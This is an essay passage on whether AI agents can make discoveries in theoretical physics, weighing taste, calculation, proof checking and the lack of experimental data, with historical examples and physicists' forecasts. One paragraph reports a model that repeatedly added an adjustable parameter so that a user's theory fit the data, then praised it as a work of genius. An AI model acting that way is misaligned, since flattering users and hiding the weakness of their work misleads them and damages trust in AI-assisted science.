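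Sous had a similar experience. He writes that during a research project, models drift, forget what they have already established, and "often struggle to identify the next meaningful step". He published this in mid-September, 11 days after Astra's release, so most of his experience must have been with earlier models.

Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, gave a more general reason at the American Physical Society's meeting in March. He argued, Chua reports, that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while physicists do their best work when they give a different one. The worry is reasonable for a program that learned by predicting text, but AI companies also train models by rewarding correct answers, which need not be the common ones. In TheoPhysEval, Astra stood by several answers that the experts had marked wrong.

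The recent successes in mathematics don't refute the argument about taste, because the machines didn't have to decide what was worth proving. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) calls the results a real achievement but points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of human work on them.

Chandra's group acknowledges that it has little evidence. Its remarks on taste come from the members' own experience and conversations, which they say they are "unable to quantify", and they make no claim about future agents. The trials of open-ended research are consistent with these remarks, since agents often settled for weak results, but few of the tasks were in theoretical physics.

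### What past discoveries owed to calculation

Sous's two historical examples, Laughlin's wavefunction and the work of Wilson and Fisher, are a useful test of this view because the idea in each can be separated from the calculation.

Laughlin had an experiment to explain. In 1982 physicists had seen the fractional quantum Hall effect when electrons filled one third of the states available to them in the magnetic field. His guess for the wavefunction was

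ψ = ∏ (zᵢ − zⱼ)^m exp(−¼ Σ |zᵢ|²),

where the product runs over all pairs of electrons and the complex number zᵢ gives the position of electron i in the sheet, in units set by the magnetic field. Swapping two electrons must change the sign of ψ, so m has to be odd. The factor (zᵢ − zⱼ)^m is tiny when two electrons are close, so they stay apart, which reduces the energy of their repulsion. With N electrons, the powers of any one z run from 0 to m(N − 1), and each power corresponds to one available state. The N electrons therefore fill about one state in m, and the experiment's one third means that m = 3.

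Once Laughlin decided to build the wavefunction from the same factor for every pair of electrons, he had only one whole number left to choose. Physicists could then check the guess by solving the problem exactly for a few electrons and comparing the results. An agent told to look for a wavefunction of this form could probably find it today. The harder step was deciding to guess the whole wavefunction instead of starting with electrons that don't repel each other and adding corrections.

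Wilson and Fisher changed the problem, which is what Chandra's group says agents do badly. One quantity they wanted was γ, which describes how sharply a magnet's response to a weak field grows near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. In 4 − ε dimensions, for the simplest kind of magnet,

γ = 1 + ε/6 + 25ε²/324 + …

Setting ε = 1 gives 1.17 with the first correction and 1.24 with the second. The accepted value in three dimensions is about 1.24, so the second correction showed how good the idea was.

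A discovery from 1973 fits Sous's argument less well. David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, calculated how the strength of a Yang–Mills force changes with distance. For the strong nuclear force, the answer depends on the sign of 11 − 2n/3, where n is the number of types of quark. With the six known types, the expression equals 7, and a positive value means the force weakens at short distances. This explained why quarks had looked almost free in high-energy collisions, and the three won a Nobel Prize for it.

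That calculation would fit well in TheoPhysEval because it has a definite theory, a known method and a checkable answer. So a calculation can itself be a major discovery. But Gerard 't Hooft had found the same sign in 1972 and mentioned it at a conference without publishing it. The result became famous when other physicists saw what it explained about the experiments. Taste mattered here too, both in choosing the question and in recognising the importance of the answer.

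### Why a consistent theory is not yet a discovery

Chang interviewed several physicists who emphasise a different limit. Marcela Carena, executive director of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told him that theories have to be tested against nature, because a theory can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. This limit applies to human theorists as much as to AI.

Lean can check a mathematical proof without any information about the world, because every step must follow from stated assumptions by fixed rules. People only have to make sure, as the Yang–Mills committee did, that the theorem means what they intended. Lean can also check what follows from a physical theory, but not whether the theory is true of the world, because that doesn't follow from the theory's assumptions.

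An old dispute about gravity shows the difference. Newton's law says that gravity weakens as 1/r², where r is distance. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1894 Asaph Hall noticed that a force weakening as 1/r^(2+δ) could account for this. It makes a nearly circular orbit turn on each revolution by an extra angle of

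2π/√(1 − δ) − 2π ≈ πδ.

Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, so δ must be about 0.00000016 to produce the 43 arcseconds. Hall's law was mathematically sound and fitted the data on Mercury, but it would also turn the Moon's orbit by nearly 140 arcseconds a century. Within a decade, astronomers knew the Moon's motion well enough to rule that out. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure for Mercury without any adjustable number. A proof checker would have accepted correct deductions from any of the three theories.

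Quantum gravity is the hardest case because nobody has data that could test a theory the way the Moon's motion tested Hall's law. To observe the quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need a collider about a million billion (10¹⁵) times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider, according to 虎嗅网. With the same magnets, a collider's radius grows in proportion to its energy, so the current radius of 4.3 kilometres would become about 450 light years. Physicists have proposed indirect tests, but none has produced a useful result. Karch thinks physics has plenty of ideas and that the problem is experiment.

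AI makes it easy to produce more theories that nobody can test. 虎嗅网 cites a German physicist who counted papers on unified field theories on Zenodo, a site where anyone can post research, and found that they had increased more than 300-fold in two years. It also describes a Reddit user who asked a model to test his ideas about physics. The model repeatedly added an adjustable number that made the theory fit the data suspiciously well, then called the result a work of genius. Hall's δ was also an adjustable number, but he could check it against the Moon's motion.

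Experts face a milder form of the same difficulty. 虎嗅网 reports that one physicist went through Chandrasekaran's proposal for quantum gravity point by point and objected that it postpones or assumes the hardest steps. These include finding a physically reasonable quantum state and proving that the theory has the symmetry of general relativity. Specialists may well settle some of these points by argument, but they have no experiment that could decide whether the whole proposal is right.

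Matt von Hippel, a former theorist who is now a science journalist, thinks this view overlooks how much of the argument in quantum gravity is about mathematics. He writes on his blog, 4 gravitons, that string theorists believe a single theory lies behind the different versions of string theory, and critics doubt it. Researchers in loop quantum gravity, a rival approach, think their theory can describe a spacetime like ours, while others think it produces a crumpled, nonsensical one. If physicists could state any of these theories as precise axioms, a proof might settle the disputes. It could eliminate some candidates without collider experiments, though it couldn't show that a surviving theory was true.

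### How far physics is behind mathematics

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows several physicists who expect their field to follow the same path as mathematics 6 to 12 months later, according to 虎嗅网's account of Kagan-Kans's interviews. Aaronson doesn't name them, and the reports include no calculation behind the figure, so it is best read as an informed guess.

The guess can still be tested. Between September and November 2026, AI proved results on several of the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis. If physics follows 6 to 12 months later, comparable results would come between March and November 2027.

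The best argument for this view is that recent doubts about AI now look mistaken. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medalist, said that the papers OpenAI released in October had almost flattened his field. Von Hippel has seen it happen in physics. Even after the Navier–Stokes result, he didn't expect Yang–Mills to be next, because he thought agreeing on what counted as a solution would be as hard as finding one.

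Something similar happened in von Hippel's old specialty, scattering amplitudes. Physicists there calculate the outcomes of particle collisions as a series of corrections, counted in loops, and each additional loop is usually much harder to calculate. At a conference in June, Anastasia Volovich called a nine-loop calculation "a benchmark" against which to measure any AI takeover. Anthropic's Claude had completed it by late September. Von Hippel thinks AI couldn't have managed this six months earlier. But the problem had a clear procedure, and another group got most of the answer at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about the result on its website, on terms that left him free to criticise it.

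Aaronson also explains why mathematics and programming came first. Companies improve a model by letting it try a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that work, so they need a quick and reliable way to check each attempt. Lean can check proofs, and many programs can be checked by running them. Von Hippel expects AI to improve quickly at any part of physics that people manage to express in Lean.

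That could include parts of quantum gravity. On 17 November Anthropic announced that Claude had solved two open problems there, both in simplified universes. The first was whether a universe full of hot gas changes abruptly or gradually into one containing a black hole as its temperature rises. Holography turns this into a problem without gravity, and physicists had set out the necessary calculation in 2003 but found it too laborious to finish. Several copies of Claude worked through each step independently, compared results and found that the change is abrupt. The other result, which was verified in Lean, is an exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

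Daniel Harlow doubts that quantum gravity can be solved in the same way. He told Kagan-Kans that nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate for the theory of quantum gravity, and that even the rules are unclear. Von Hippel agrees, despite his hopes for proofs. He writes that solving quantum gravity is a matter of "which bullets you're willing to bite", meaning which unwelcome consequences a physicist will accept, and that technical skill can't settle this.

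Matthew Schwartz thinks the obstacle is temporary. He predicts that by next summer AI will do most of the creative steps and write papers from start to finish, and that a year later people won't understand what it is doing. He may be right about papers, but a discovery that depends on a new experiment will take as long as the experiment does. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. Most of those 48 years would have passed even if the theorists had worked faster. The comparison with mathematics is therefore strongest for results that physicists can check by proof or calculation. Physics already seems to have caught up with mathematics in calculation itself.

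### What cheap calculation could do

Even if people still choose every question, they might make discoveries faster when calculations cost almost nothing. Chandra and colleagues expect agents to speed up discovery in the near future, which they say might lead to breakthroughs on old problems. Michael Brenner of Harvard, who also leads research on AI for science at Google, told Chang that there has never been a better time to be a physicist and that he wishes he were a graduate student now. Jim Halverson of Northeastern University, who advises the AI startup Physical Superintelligence, hopes physicists will build "intellectual skyscrapers", which he compares to the real ones built in the industrial age.

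Brenner and Halverson both work with companies that would benefit if they were right. The nine-loop calculation is a more concrete argument. It cost about $1,000, which von Hippel says is less than the annual travel budget in grants he has applied for. He says it reveals a lot about what a physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. His rule of thumb is that AI can probably solve a problem if someone with better programming skills, or expertise in another field, could have solved it.

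The gain from faster calculation depends on how much of the work is calculation. Harlow estimates that by the time he can start to calculate, he may already have done 95% of the work. If so, instant calculation would shorten his projects by only 5%. A physicist who spends 80% of a project calculating could finish in a fifth of the time.

This arithmetic probably underestimates the benefit to someone like Harlow. When a calculation takes months, a physicist has to think hard about whether to start it. If an agent can do it overnight, the physicist can try ten half-formed ideas and drop those that fail, so fast calculation replaces some of the thinking. An agent helps less when the difficulty is conceptual and there is nothing definite to calculate, which Harlow says is the usual situation in quantum gravity.

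Schwartz made the boldest version of this claim at the March meeting, saying physicists who use AI could give the world 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. He offered no way to check the number. That many Einsteins would also need many unexplained facts to work with, like the one Einstein had about Mercury's orbit.

### Whether agents can learn taste

Schwartz and Ginsberg disagreed openly at that meeting, but their disagreement is largely about timing. Ginsberg qualified his claim that asking questions is "100% our domain" with "at least so far". Both predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within ten years, while Chandra's group makes no forecast.

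The evidence is mixed. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, but it could see a score after each one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success in real research is often hard to verify and that researchers have to backtrack or try unconventional approaches. Nobody has measured either skill in theoretical physics on a scale comparable to TheoPhysEval's.

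Taste is hard to measure because physicists don't fully agree on it. A developer could use the plentiful citation data to train a model to predict which papers physicists will cite. But Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, worry that a model predicting a paper's impact may just be responding to its authors' prestige or the topic's popularity. Such a model might have learned what is fashionable, and Ginsberg's complaint about consensus answers would apply to it.

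A better test would have agents and specialists propose problems in the same subfield. Other specialists would then choose those they most wanted to work on, without knowing who had proposed them. After two years, the organisers would check which problems had led to results that other physicists used. The first stage would measure whether agents share physicists' taste in problems, and the second would measure whether that taste predicts useful results.

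If the specialists chose the agents' problems as often as human ones, Chandra and colleagues would have good reason to drop their claim about taste. If an agent gave up on a hard problem and found a simpler one that physicists then built on, that would answer their point about changing direction. Schwartz's forecast has an earlier deadline, the autumn of 2027. It will have been wrong if physicists are still supplying the main ideas for most AI-assisted papers then, though AI might still learn taste later.

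### Whether calculation or data is the bottleneck

Carena and von Hippel could both be right, because they are mostly talking about different problems. Smidt (2026) writes in *Physics Is Different* that the branches of physics differ in scale, infrastructure and standards of evidence, so machine learning helps some much more than others.

To find the next correction to a scattering amplitude, a theorist needs only a longer calculation, and AI has already helped with that. Before Laughlin's work, physicists had clear measurements of the fractional quantum Hall effect but needed a theory to explain them. An agent might do well on a similar puzzle today, since it could test each guess against existing data. Existing data don't settle what dark matter consists of, because many proposed particles would fit the gravitational effects astronomers see on galaxies. More calculation can show what each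 proposal predicts, but physicists still need a detector or telescope to tell the particles apart.

Once calculation is easy, physicists will see which fields the difficulty of calculation was holding back. Old problems in those fields should be solved within a year or two, while physicists in fields that lack data will write more papers but go on disagreeing about the same things. No one could tell these cases apart by counting all the papers, so someone would have to list the open problems in each subfield now and check the list later.

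If an agent used only published measurements to propose a theory, and an experiment then confirmed a new and precise prediction of that theory, that would be a reason to reconsider the view that physics mainly lacks data. An experiment would still have settled whether the theory was right, as Carena says it must, but the data needed to find the theory would already have existed. In quantum gravity, a proof that one of the main approaches can't produce a spacetime like ours would show that missing mathematics had been part of the problem.

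AI might instead settle the mathematical disputes that von Hippel lists and leave physicists with three consistent theories and no way to choose between them. Anyone who had expected calculation to solve quantum gravity would then have to accept that the field needs experiments.

### What counts as a discovery

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a discovery, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. For example, the proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, which left many physicists unmoved, is a discovery if it only has to establish something important that nobody could establish before, but not if it has to change what physicists believe about nature.

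People also disagree about whether someone has to understand the result. Overbye (2020) recalls in *Can a Computer Devise a Theory of Everything?* that Stephen Hawking suggested in 1980 that computers would probably put the final touches to a theory of everything. The physicists Overbye consulted thought a computer might find such a theory, though not soon, and with no guarantee that people would understand it. Mathematical physicists have already had this problem with the Yang–Mills proof. The committee that examined it used AI to digest the Lean code and admitted in November that it didn't fully understand the proof.

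Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that it doesn't matter who creates knowledge as long as people can understand it. Physicists could test whether they understand an AI's theory by trying to use it to predict something new without the AI's help. Schwartz expects them to fail such tests eventually, and has compared people facing a theory of everything to cats, which will never understand chess. Even then, experimenters could confirm a theory's predictions without understanding where they came from. Whether such a theory would be a discovery or just a very good forecasting tool depends on what one wants from physics.

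Others care about who did the work, not only whether the answer is correct. Janna Levin, a theoretical astrophysicist at Barnard College, told Chang that she feels an urgent need to finish her current research while a dated record can still show that she did it before AI could have. She kept the details vague so that nobody could type them into a model and publish first.

Kagan-Kans asked several physicists whether they would accept a theory of quantum gravity if it meant the end of physics done by people. Schwartz joked that this was selling one's soul to the devil, and said he would take the deal. Harlow said he wouldn't, and that he probably wouldn't even read the answer but would go find a bar where he could play the piano.
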